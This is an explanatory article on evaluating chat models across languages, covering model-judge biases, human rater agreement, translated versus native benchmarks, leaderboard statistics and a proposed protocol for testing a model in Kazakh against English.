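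Visitors to crowd voting sites such as LM Arena see two replies to their prompt, without the models' names, and vote for the better one. The voters don't need to be paid, but they tend to judge visible features such as length, layout and tone, so a confident reply with a made-up deadline may beat a cautious, correct one.

Model judges cost far less than human raters. Liu, Fan and Fu (2026), in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, paid about $3 per 1,000 judgments when GPT-6.1 graded open-ended replies, and $0.62 with the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. Jev, a model that outputs only the probability of each possible verdict, cost $0.08. According to the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings...* (2026), model judges are known to favour replies in a particular position, longer replies, and their own output. Position bias is easy to test by swapping the two replies.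 GPT-6.1 chose the same reply in both orders in 94.6% of pairs, and Qwen in only 76.6%.

### Ranking models and grading single replies

A judge that ranks models well can still be bad at grading single replies. Agreement on rankings is the share of model pairs that the judge puts in the same order as people, based on average scores. Agreement on single replies is how often the judge gives the same verdict as people when comparing two models' replies to the same prompt. The verdict can be that the first is better, the second is better, or they are equal.

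In this example, people and a judge score the replies of models A and B to five prompts.

| Prompt | People: A | People: B | Judge: A | Judge: B | Same verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 | No |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | No |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | No |
| 5 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 6 | Yes |
| Average | 6.2 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 5.6 | |

The judge and the human raters both rank A above B, so they agree perfectly on the ranking. But they give the same verdict on only two of the five prompts.

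Random mistakes mostly cancel out in an average. In WMT25, people rated 460 open-ended replies per model. If a judge's scores were typically off by 1.5 points at random, its average for a model would be off by only about 1.5 ÷ √460 = 0.07 points. Mistakes that all go in the same direction don't cancel out, however many replies there are.

Kocmi and colleagues gave model judges the same rubrics as the human raters and measured both kinds of agreement on a scale from 0 to 1.

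| Judge | Open-ended: ranking | Open-ended: single replies | Summaries: ranking | Summaries: single replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.95 | 0.56 | – | – |
| Command A | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The 16 models with open-ended replies form 120 pairs, so the best judges put only about six pairs in the wrong order. Some of those may have been nearly tied, since the human averages of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 0.04 points. The results for single replies are much weaker. Mistral 7B, which ranked models barely better than chance, still reached 0.45, so 0.57 is not a large improvement. The best judges also did worse on naturalness (0.55) than on instruction following (0.59).

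GPT-4.1 gave perfect scores to almost every summary by between four and nine of the models, so it couldn't distinguish good summaries from excellent ones. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that judges may get the ranking right for the wrong reasons, by responding to features of the text that the rubric doesn't cover.

The human summary ratings have weaknesses too. When raters didn't know a review's language, they read an English translation by Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a mistranslation could make a faithful summary look wrong.

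### How well trained raters agree

Model judges are tested against human ratings, but a judge's agreement with those ratings means little if people don't agree with each other. The best evidence that people can agree comes from *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), which collected 81,014 annotations of model replies in 47 language varieties, covering fluency, tone, local tone and local facts. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.84, compared with 0.54 for Pariksha, an earlier dataset in ten languages.

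MENLO's raters had to pass a screening test, worked from rubrics with examples, and got feedback from one or two experts per language. This probably explains much of their high agreement (an alpha of 0.84), but it may also hide real differences of opinion. For example, if the expert considers *ça fait sens* an anglicism, raters may learn to mark it down even if they say it themselves. The agreement shows that the raters applied a common standard, but other speakers might not share it.

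Model judges still don't match these raters well. Liu and colleagues found that on MENLO pairs where people had rated one reply higher, GPT-6.1 chose the same reply 72.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it scored replies individually, its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.30 with human scores. It used little reasoning and gave no explanations, so it might do better with more of either. But Qwen3.8-27B agreed with people 74.7% of the time with reasoning switched off, so a stronger model isn't necessarily a better judge.

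### The same content in different languages

If a judge accepts an answer in English and rejects an exact translation in Swahili, at least one verdict is wrong. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models on parallel content in up to 25 languages. They treated a judge's verdicts in each language as if they came from a different rater, and measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa:

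κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The average kappa was about 0.3, which other papers often cite as evidence that judges are unreliable. But all the answers in the test were correct, which makes kappa hard to interpret. On one reading test, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers. At that rate, its verdicts in two languages would agree by chance about 95% of the time (0.977² + 0.023²). Its kappa was only 0.14, but working backwards from that figure gives actual agreement of about 96%. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) warns about the same distortion. Some of the inconsistency was real, though. The same calculation for GPT-4o on maths answers gives about 80% agreement, so about one verdict in five changed between two languages.

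Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by pairing each of 311 multiple-choice questions with one right and one wrong answer. In 22 other languages, GPT-6.1 gave the same verdict as in English 97.8% of the time, and its kappa across all 23 languages was 0.95. Qwen3.8-27B matched its English verdicts 85.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.63. A strong current model is therefore very consistent across languages when there is a correct answer that it probably knows.

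Cheaper judges made different mistakes. In lower-resource languages, Jev often accepted wrong answers that it had rejected in English, and in Yoruba its verdict matched the English one only 77.5% of the time. Qwen more often rejected correct answers. Switching judges could therefore change a model's measured accuracy in Yoruba even if its answers stayed the same.

Comparisons of two replies are less stable. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, took 419 pairs in which one reply clearly follows the instruction better, and had a model translate them into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. Four small, fast models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, changed 10.7% to 14.4% of their verdicts when judging the translations. Some of these verdicts were probably close calls that any rewording would have changed. But all four judges were less accurate in Chinese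 than in English, by 2.7 to 6 points, and removing 19 items with suspect translations made little difference.

### Whether judges favour English

The answer depends on whether the judge sees two languages side by side or grades one reply at a time.

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven judges choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and one in another language. When the question was in English, most judges leaned towards the English answer whether or not it was correct. When the question was in the other language, the results varied, with Aya Expanse still favouring English and M-Prometheus, a model trained as a multilingual judge, favouring the other language. Yin's four judges showed no such preference for English. When they compared a good English reply with its Chinese translation, they called a tie in 82% to 98% of cases, and otherwise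 chose the Chinese version more often.

Model judges that grade one reply at a time can be more generous in lower-resource languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores given to professional translations of the same replies in 23 languages. Average scores differed by about half a point on a 1-to-5 scale, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. Reward models, which score replies during training, showed the same pattern without using a rubric, so the wording of a translated rubric can't be the whole explanation.

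The usual test of a judge, whether it picks the better of two replies, doesn't detect this bias. Suppose a judge gives a good reply 4.0 and a bad one 3.0 in Italian, but gives their Hindi translations 4.5 and 3.5. It ranks them correctly in both languages, but with a pass mark of 3.4, the bad reply passes only in Hindi. In the study, the share of replies above a common threshold differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. The bias can also hide a real gap, because a model that writes worse Hindi than Italian could get the same score in both.

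The direction of this bias varies. Across the four open models Mehrabi and colleagues tested, lower-resource languages scored 0.13 points above English with one style of prompt and 0.21 points below it with another, though the two prompts covered somewhat different tasks.

Model judges may also reward text because it is familiar. *Fairness or Fluency?* measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a model finds a text less predictable. M-Prometheus tended to prefer the more predictable answer, but the correlation was modest (about −0.3 to −0.4), and English answers still had an advantage when perplexity was equal. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* instead found that less predictable replies scored higher. The studies used different material and formats, so it isn't clear why their results differ. The clearest case of model judges rewarding fluent text that people reject is still Egyptian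 Arabic, where the judges gave high scores to translations in Modern Standard Arabic.

### Instructions, rubrics and references

Translating a model judge's instructions into the language of the reply doesn't reliably help. Liu and colleagues found that the judge Jev checked answers correctly 89.4% of the time with English instructions and 89.2% with translated ones. The translated instructions also made the prompts longer.

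Mehrabi and colleagues found that the effect depends on the judge. The table shows how well four open models' scores for translations in African languages correlated with human scores.

| Judge | English instructions | Translated instructions | Reply translated into English first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
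| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Aya, a model trained specifically for multilingual use, did much worse with translated instructions. Native speakers had checked only some of those translations, so poor wording may partly explain the drop. Translating the reply into English before grading it lowered the correlation for all four judges, probably because translation hides errors in the original. None of the correlations is high, but these are older models, and stronger ones may do better.

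Seeing a second reply helps a model judge more than a detailed rubric does. When GPT-4.1 scored MENLO's replies one at a time, its scores gave the correct result, whether a win or a tie, in 41.7% of pairs. When it scored both replies together, this rose to 59.2%. Adding detailed rubrics raised the average for eight judges by 2.5 points when they saw one reply and by about 1 point when they saw two. Fu and Liu found that GPT-4o became more consistent between languages when asked to explain its verdicts, but not when given detailed rubrics.

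Model judges are still unreliable when they have a text to check against. In another of Liu and colleagues' tests, judges decided whether each sentence of an answer was relevant and supported by the passages provided. GPT-6.1's accuracy, averaged over supported and unsupported sentences, was 73.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

Training a judge on human ratings works better. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a version of Llama 4 Scout on MENLO, and it agreed with the ratings about as well as human annotators did. They also used a smaller trained judge to improve a chat model's replies. Human raters confirmed that the replies had improved, but model judges overestimated the improvement by 0.6 points. A developer who trains a model with one judge and measures progress with another may therefore see more progress than users do.

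### What a language leaderboard ranks

LM Arena also publishes separate rankings for some languages, each based on votes on prompts in that language. A high place in the German ranking means that the people who wrote German prompts tended to prefer the model's replies. Anyone can vote, so the voters may include learners and people who barely know the language. Voters also choose the prompts, so if many of them ask for code, the ranking will partly measure coding.

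Such rankings usually turn votes into ratings, on a scale where the gap between two models predicts how often one beats the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

A model that leads another by 100 points should beat it 64% of the time, and one that leads by 20 points should win 53% of the time. With 300 votes between two models, the margin of error is almost 6 percentage points, so a 20-point lead could easily be due to chance. Pooling each model's votes against all its opponents reduces the error, but in a language with few voters, the order of many models will still be uncertain.

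The ratings are also relative, because each depends on how the other models did in the same language. If every model wrote poor Turkish, the least bad would still come first in a Turkish ranking. A model rated 1,450 in English and 1,400 in Turkish isn't necessarily worse in Turkish. These rankings can help a Turkish speaker choose between models, but they can't be used to compare a model's Turkish with its English.

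### Too few qualified raters

WMT25 had 19 organisers from universities and large companies, but its human ratings still don't cover every task, model or language. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the gaps to their budget and the availability of annotators. For open-ended replies, the ratings cover only ten of the 20 language versions. The Turkish and Swedish ratings of summaries weren't ready when the paper came out.

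Many researchers use a model judge instead, often without checking it in the language being graded. The survey examined 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual or lower-resource settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human ratings or known answers in at least one language, though not always in the language being graded. One paper built a judge for dialogues in five languages but checked it against human ratings only in English. Eight papers made no direct check, and three of those graded text in lower-resource languages. Ten of the 33 used only GPT models as judges, so a bias shared by those models would have gone unnoticed.

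Combining several judges only partly fixes their inconsistency across languages. Fu and Liu had three open models give yes-or-no verdicts and took the majority vote. The vote was usually more consistent than the least consistent model, but it beat the most consistent one on only two of five tasks.

A model judge's confidence could help decide which replies to send to the few available human raters. When choosing between two replies, the judge Jev agreed with people 74.6% of the time overall, and 86.7% of the time on the 38% of pairs where it gave its choice a probability of at least 95%. But when scoring single replies from 1 to 5, it was that confident about fewer than 2% of them, so human raters would still have to read almost all of them.

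## Building a test that supports a claim about a language

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its chat model serves Kazakh speakers as well as English speakers. The test needs to include the kinds of conversation that Kazakh speakers actually have with chat models, including ones with several turns. Because the claim compares two languages, the English tasks must be about as hard as the Kazakh ones, and the graders must be equally strict in both. Each task also needs repeated runs, because a model can succeed once and fail the next time.

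Few existing tests come close to supporting a claim about a language. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 containing tests in languages other than English. About two thirds of the papers only had models choose or label something, and fewer than a quarter focused on writing. Yet when the researchers sorted 10,000 user requests in each of six languages, writing tasks made up 30% to 45% of them. All six languages are widely spoken, and the requests came from sites used mainly for research, so speakers of a smaller language such as Kazakh may want other things.

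The requirements for realistic prompts and equal difficulty also conflict. Kazakh speakers write the most realistic Kazakh prompts, but the easiest way to get tasks of equal difficulty is to translate the English ones.

### Translated, localised and native items

Researchers can translate English test items, localise them, or collect native ones. A native item starts from something a speaker of the language would request, such as, in Kazakh, a speech for a *tusau kesu*, the ceremony for a child's first steps.

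Native items are common in multilingual tests overall. Wu and colleagues found that 61.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed used text in its original language. Native items are much rarer in tests that require models to generate text. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 such public tests, only four of which were collected directly in the target languages.

Native test items can make languages hard to compare. *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* (Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from tests of grammatical analysis. A commonly used English collection draws on nine kinds of text, including fiction and speech, while the Yoruba and Wolof collections contain only Bible text. A lower score in Yoruba could therefore come from the language or the genre.

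Translated items avoid this problem but leave out whatever English speakers wouldn't have written. For example, a test translated from English would not include the Indonesian proverb "bamboo shoots are not far from the clump". Choenni and colleagues cite a study in which models didn't understand this proverb, although they understood its English equivalent, "the apple doesn't fall far from the tree".

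Translation can also change which model wins. Kreutzer and colleagues took 250 prompts that people had written in each of five languages, translated them into another language and back, and had GPT-4o compare the replies of two small models, Aya Expanse 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The table shows Aya's lead, the percentage of prompts it won minus the percentage Gemma won.

| Prompts | Turkish | Chinese | Average of five languages |
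|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29 | −21 | 18 |
| Translated by Google Translate | 42 | −19 | 20 |
| Translated by Command A | 42 | −8 | 23 |
| Translated by NLLB | 43 | 16 | 26 |
| Translated by Aya Expanse 32B | 40 | 20 | 32 |

Aya's lead in Turkish grew whichever of the four translators was used. In Chinese, the winner changed with two of the translators, although none of Gemma's leads there was statistically significant. The researchers suspect that Aya handles odd phrasing better because its training data included translated text. Its average lead was largest when the translator was a bigger model from its own family, even though NLLB's translations were slightly worse. Translating twice probably exaggerates the effect, but developers should still avoid testing a model on prompts that a related model translated.

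Machine translation can make a test easier. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) found that leading models did at least as well on machine-translated questions as on human-translated ones in some African languages, including Igbo on two medical tests. The paper suggests that the models had learned from machine-translated text, or that they handle it better than text written by people. If so, scores on the machine-translated questions overstate how well the models understand what Igbo speakers write.

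Checking the translations helps. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) analysed errors in Icelandic tests and found clear differences between tests written or translated by people and machine-produced ones, especially where nobody had corrected the machine's output. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) improves machine translation by generating several candidates and ranking them against each other over several rounds. In Marco-Bench-MIF, careful localisation raised scores in Yoruba but hardly changed them in Arabic or Chinese.

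### Do native tests agree better with people?

The best-known evidence for native tests comes from Wu and colleagues. They ranked 30 models by their scores on several tests and compared each ranking with people's votes on LM Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. The table gives Spearman's rank correlations for Chinese.

| Test | Subject | Origin of the Chinese items | Correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|---|
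| MGSM | School maths | Human translation | 0.86 |
| ARC | Science questions | Machine translation | 0.82 |
| CMMLU | Exam questions | Native | 0.68 |
| GlobalMMLU | Exam questions | Human translation | 0.49 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | Machine translation | 0.47 |
| XQuAD | Reading | Human translation | 0.11 |

Wu and colleagues conclude from the three exam tests that translation isn't enough. But they compared the tests only in Chinese, and two translated tests agreed with the votes better than the native one did. The subject of a test seems to matter at least as much as where its items came from.

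Translation errors don't seem to be the main reason MMLU did badly, since human translation raised the correlation by at most 0.03 in any of the five languages tested. The native exam may agree better with Chinese voters because it covers different material. With only thirty models, the 95% range for the correlation is about 0.43 to 0.84 for CMMLU and 0.14 to 0.71 for machine-translated MMLU, so the true difference could be much smaller than the measured one.

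*Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) also compared translated tests with LM Arena votes, but concluded that the tests can be a reliable stand-in for human preference.

None of these correlations would support the claim about Kazakh, because they show only whether a test ranks models correctly within one language. A Kazakh test could rank 30 models perfectly and still be much harder than its English version.

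### Machine-translated tests in 198 languages

Many languages would have no test without machine translation. Choenni and colleagues used NLLB to translate four tests into 198 languages. The tests required a model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences mean the same thing, which cause or effect is more plausible, and which ending fits a story. The researchers ran them on XLM-R, an older model that can't chat, and two instruction-tuned models, BLOOMZ and Aya.

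Scores on machine-translated and human-translated items hardly differed, so the 2024 version of the paper calls machine translation a reliable alternative. The version presented at WMT in 2025 describes machine translation as not yet fully reliable. This caution is justified, because the researchers could compare the two kinds of translation only in the 7 to 15 languages per task that had human versions. They had to assume that the result held for the remaining languages.

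The study's other main finding, which matters more for Kazakh, is that the low-resource languages researchers usually test gave scores up to 7% higher than a wider range of low-resource languages did. A good result in Swahili is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do in an untested language. In languages absent from the models' training data, a much simpler program did about as well as the models, so a score above chance doesn't show that a model has learned the language.

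Each of the four tasks has a small set of fixed answers, and slightly odd wording often doesn't change which one is right. In a conversation, the wording of the prompt can affect the language, tone and content of the reply, so these results don't show that machine-translated prompts are good enough for testing conversation.

### Keeping a translated task solvable

Translation can break an agent task when, as in SEATauBench, some product names no longer match the shop's catalogue.

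Kuang and colleagues designed a procedure called BabelFlow to prevent this, and used it to build BabelArena:

1. A model reads and runs the original test to find every piece of text that the program uses, and notes which pieces have to match.
2. It sorts them into three groups. Order numbers, tool names and source documents stay as they are. Instructions and descriptions get an ordinary translation. Product names, cities and other shared terms get one translation, which the program reuses everywhere.
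3. A second model translates the extracted text, and the program puts it back in its original place.
4. Three models from different developers run the original and translated versions side by side, performing the same actions in both, and list anything that differs.
5. Human reviewers discard false alarms and send real faults back for correction. When no faults remain, they check a random sample of tasks from start to finish.

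The researchers tested the procedure on 40 tasks translated into Chinese.

| Method | Tasks with broken references | Tasks that behaved differently | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating each piece separately | 20% | 5% | 1.00 |
| Reusing shared translations | 7.5% | 2.5% | 1.78 |
| Full BabelFlow | 2.5% | 0% | 3.35 |

The number of tasks with broken references fell from eight to one. Most of that improvement came from reusing translations, the part of the procedure that takes less work. None of the 40 tasks behaved differently, but with so few tasks, the true rate could still be about 7%.

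BabelArena includes Kazakh, but this check covered only Chinese, a language the models handle much better. A model, not a person, graded the Kazakh translations. Qwen 3.7 Plus produced those translations, and two other Qwen models were tested on them. If Kreutzer and colleagues' result for Aya holds more generally, those two models may have had a small advantage.

### What developers report

Developers often publish multilingual scores with a new model, but few of these scores come from conversations. Kreutzer and colleagues looked at releases of open models and found that the most common tests with written answers covered translation, school maths and news summaries. The most popular test overall was a translated version of MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions originally in English.

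Two developers' scores on "multilingual MMLU" may not be comparable. OpenAI published its own multilingual version, while Meta used Google Translate for its Llama 3 report. *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that OpenAI had earlier used Microsoft's Azure Translator for GPT-4, and points out that scores on machine-translated tests measure the translation tool as well as the model. Developers also score answers differently. Some use the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, and others use the letter it writes. They rarely say which method they used, and some don't say which languages they tested.

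The wording of the instruction also affects scores. Kreutzer and colleagues gave three small models the same German multiple-choice questions with six wordings of an English instruction to answer with only the letter. Aya's score ranged from 42.4% to 48.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B ranked first with one wording and last with another.

A high score on translated MMLU in Kazakh would show that a model can read exam questions in Kazakh and knows many of the answers. It wouldn't show whether the model can write Kazakh or sustain a conversation, because the model only has to answer with a letter. A low score would be more informative if people had checked the translation and the model did much better on the same questions in English. The model would then probably have trouble understanding Kazakh in a chat as well.

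Multiple-choice questions can be more informative if the options are removed and the model has to answer in its own words. Kreutzer and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had yet tried this in several languages.

### Two hundred paired conversations

Suppose researchers write 200 scenarios in both English and Kazakh and run one conversation for each version. The model succeeds in 160 of the English conversations (80%) and 144 of the Kazakh ones (72%). The eight-point gap could reflect a real difference in performance, or it could be due to chance.

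If the researchers treat the results as two separate samples, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 200 + 0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 200) = 0.083,

or 8.3 points. The true gap could then be anywhere from −0.3 to 16.3 points, which includes zero. But this calculation ignores the fact that the scenarios are the same in both languages. The paired results look like this:

| | Kazakh succeeds | Kazakh fails |
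|---|---|---|
| English succeeds | 134 | 26 |
| English fails | 10 | 30 |

In 164 scenarios, the result was the same in both languages. Some scenarios are easy and some are hard, and pairing stops this variation from blurring the comparison. All the evidence of a gap comes from the other 36 scenarios, of which 26 succeeded only in English and 10 only in Kazakh. The margin is now

margin = 1.96 × √(26 + 10 − (26 − 10)² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 = 0.058,

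or 5.8 points. The true gap is probably between 2.2 and 13.8 points, so the model does do worse on the Kazakh versions. Whether the language itself is the reason still depends on the scenarios being equally hard and the graders equally strict.

Repeated runs need some care. If the model attempts each scenario three times in each language, the researchers have 600 conversations per language but still only 200 scenarios, and attempts at the same scenario tend to have the same result. They should calculate the difference between the two success rates for each scenario first, and then use

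margin = 1.96 × (standard deviation of the differences) ÷ √(number of scenarios).

Treating the 600 conversations as independent would understate the margin of error. The repeated runs also make it possible to report Pass^k, which measures how dependable the model is.

Testing many languages also raises the chance of a false alarm. A developer that compares English with 22 languages at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one, even if the model is equally good in all of them. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, would widen the Kazakh margin to about nine points, so the eight-point gap would no longer count as resolved. If the researchers had decided in advance to test only Kazakh, they wouldn't need the correction.

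### Showing that there is no gap

The developer wants to claim that the model is as good in Kazakh as in English, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't support that claim. If the model succeeds in 32 of 40 scenarios in English and 29 of 40 in Kazakh, the gap is 7.5 points, and the margin of error on that gap could easily be 13 points. The difference wouldn't be significant, but the true gap could be as large as 20 points.

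Instead, the developer has to decide how large a gap would still count as "as well as", and then test enough scenarios to rule out anything larger. The number of paired scenarios needed is about

n = 7.84 × (share of pairs with different results) ÷ (largest acceptable gap)².

This gives the test an 80% chance of supporting the claim if the model really is equally good in both languages. The table assumes that 18% of pairs have different results, as in the example. For separate samples, it assumes an 80% success rate in both languages.

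| Largest acceptable gap | Paired scenarios | Scenarios per language, separate samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 140 | 250 |
| 5 points | 565 | 1,000 |
| 3 points | 1,570 | 2,790 |

Kreutzer and colleagues report that most multilingual tests that involve writing have fewer than 500 prompts per language. Such a test can reveal a large gap but usually can't rule out a small one. The number of prompts needed depends on how much the results differ. When the researchers compared Aya with Qwen 2.5 7B, a few Hebrew prompts were enough to show which model was better, but 300 Chinese prompts were not.

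### A protocol

Kreutzer and colleagues end their paper with a checklist for multilingual tests. It covers, for example, whether the prompts represent each language, whether the metrics are comparable across languages, and whether the test is large enough. It omits the number of turns and how well people do on the same tasks. The following steps add both to the checklist.

1. **State the claim precisely.** "Serves Kazakh speakers" might become "completes everyday tasks for adults in Kazakhstan who write in Kazakh, with a success rate no more than five points below English". The developer should fix the acceptable gap before seeing any results.
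2. **Write scenarios, not sentences.** Each scenario lists the facts and the user's goal, such as cancelling an order that hasn't shipped. Native speakers then write the messages in their own words in each language, which keeps the pairing without translating the prompts. Half of the scenarios should come from Kazakh speakers, or the test will contain only what English speakers want. Someone fluent in both languages checks that the two versions ask for the same thing.
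3. **Try the scenarios on people.** If Kazakh speakers answer the Kazakh versions and English speakers the English ones, their results show whether one set is harder. They also show what score a good human reply gets.
4. **Run real exchanges.** The user's next message should depend on the model's reply, and each scenario needs at least three attempts at the settings that customers get. Settings can decide the result. In Japanese, Qwen led Aya by 3 points at a temperature of 0.75, while Aya led by 43 points at 1.0.
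5. **Check the graders in both languages.** One method is to plant the same faults, such as a wrong deadline, in English and Kazakh replies and count how many the graders catch. If they catch 90% in English and 60% in Kazakh, the Kazakh scores are too high.
6. **Score each ability separately.** The table below suggests a measure for each one.
7. **Publish enough for others to check.** This includes the prompts, replies, individual scores, grading instructions, settings and exact model versions. The developer should also have someone read a sample of failures, to find faults in the test itself.

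| Ability | What to record in Kazakh | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in the right language | Unwanted switches, including to Russian | A language detector, then a Kazakh speaker |
| Obeying constraints | Constraints obeyed singly and all together | A program that handles Kazakh suffixes |
| Keeping a dialogue going | Whether the last reply respects earlier messages | A Kazakh speaker with a list of requirements |
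| Completing the task | Whether the order, booking or document ends up right | A program |
| Sounding natural | Ratings of the model's replies mixed with human ones | Several native speakers |
| Translating | Meaning errors in both directions | A bilingual person with rules for each text |
| Correcting a learner | Errors fixed, correct text changed, false explanations | A teacher of Kazakh |

Kazakh and Russian are both commonly written in Cyrillic, so a check that looks only at the script would miss a switch from one to the other. Many users also mix the two languages, so the scenario should state which language they expect in reply. The corrections row can't use the usual pairing, because learners of Kazakh and learners of English make different mistakes, so it needs the larger, separate samples.

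Even a modest test takes a lot of work to grade. Testing 200 scenarios in two languages, with three attempts at each, produces 1,200 conversations. At five minutes per conversation, one rater would need 100 hours, and 565 scenarios would take about 280 hours. A developer can save time by having programs grade what they can and people rate a random sample of the rest, as long as the developer recalculates the margins of error for the smaller sample.

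The developer shouldn't average the seven scores, because a high score for task completion could hide a low one for naturalness. If only task completion meets the agreed margin, the developer can say that the model completes tasks about as well in Kazakh as in English, but not that it serves Kazakh speakers equally well.
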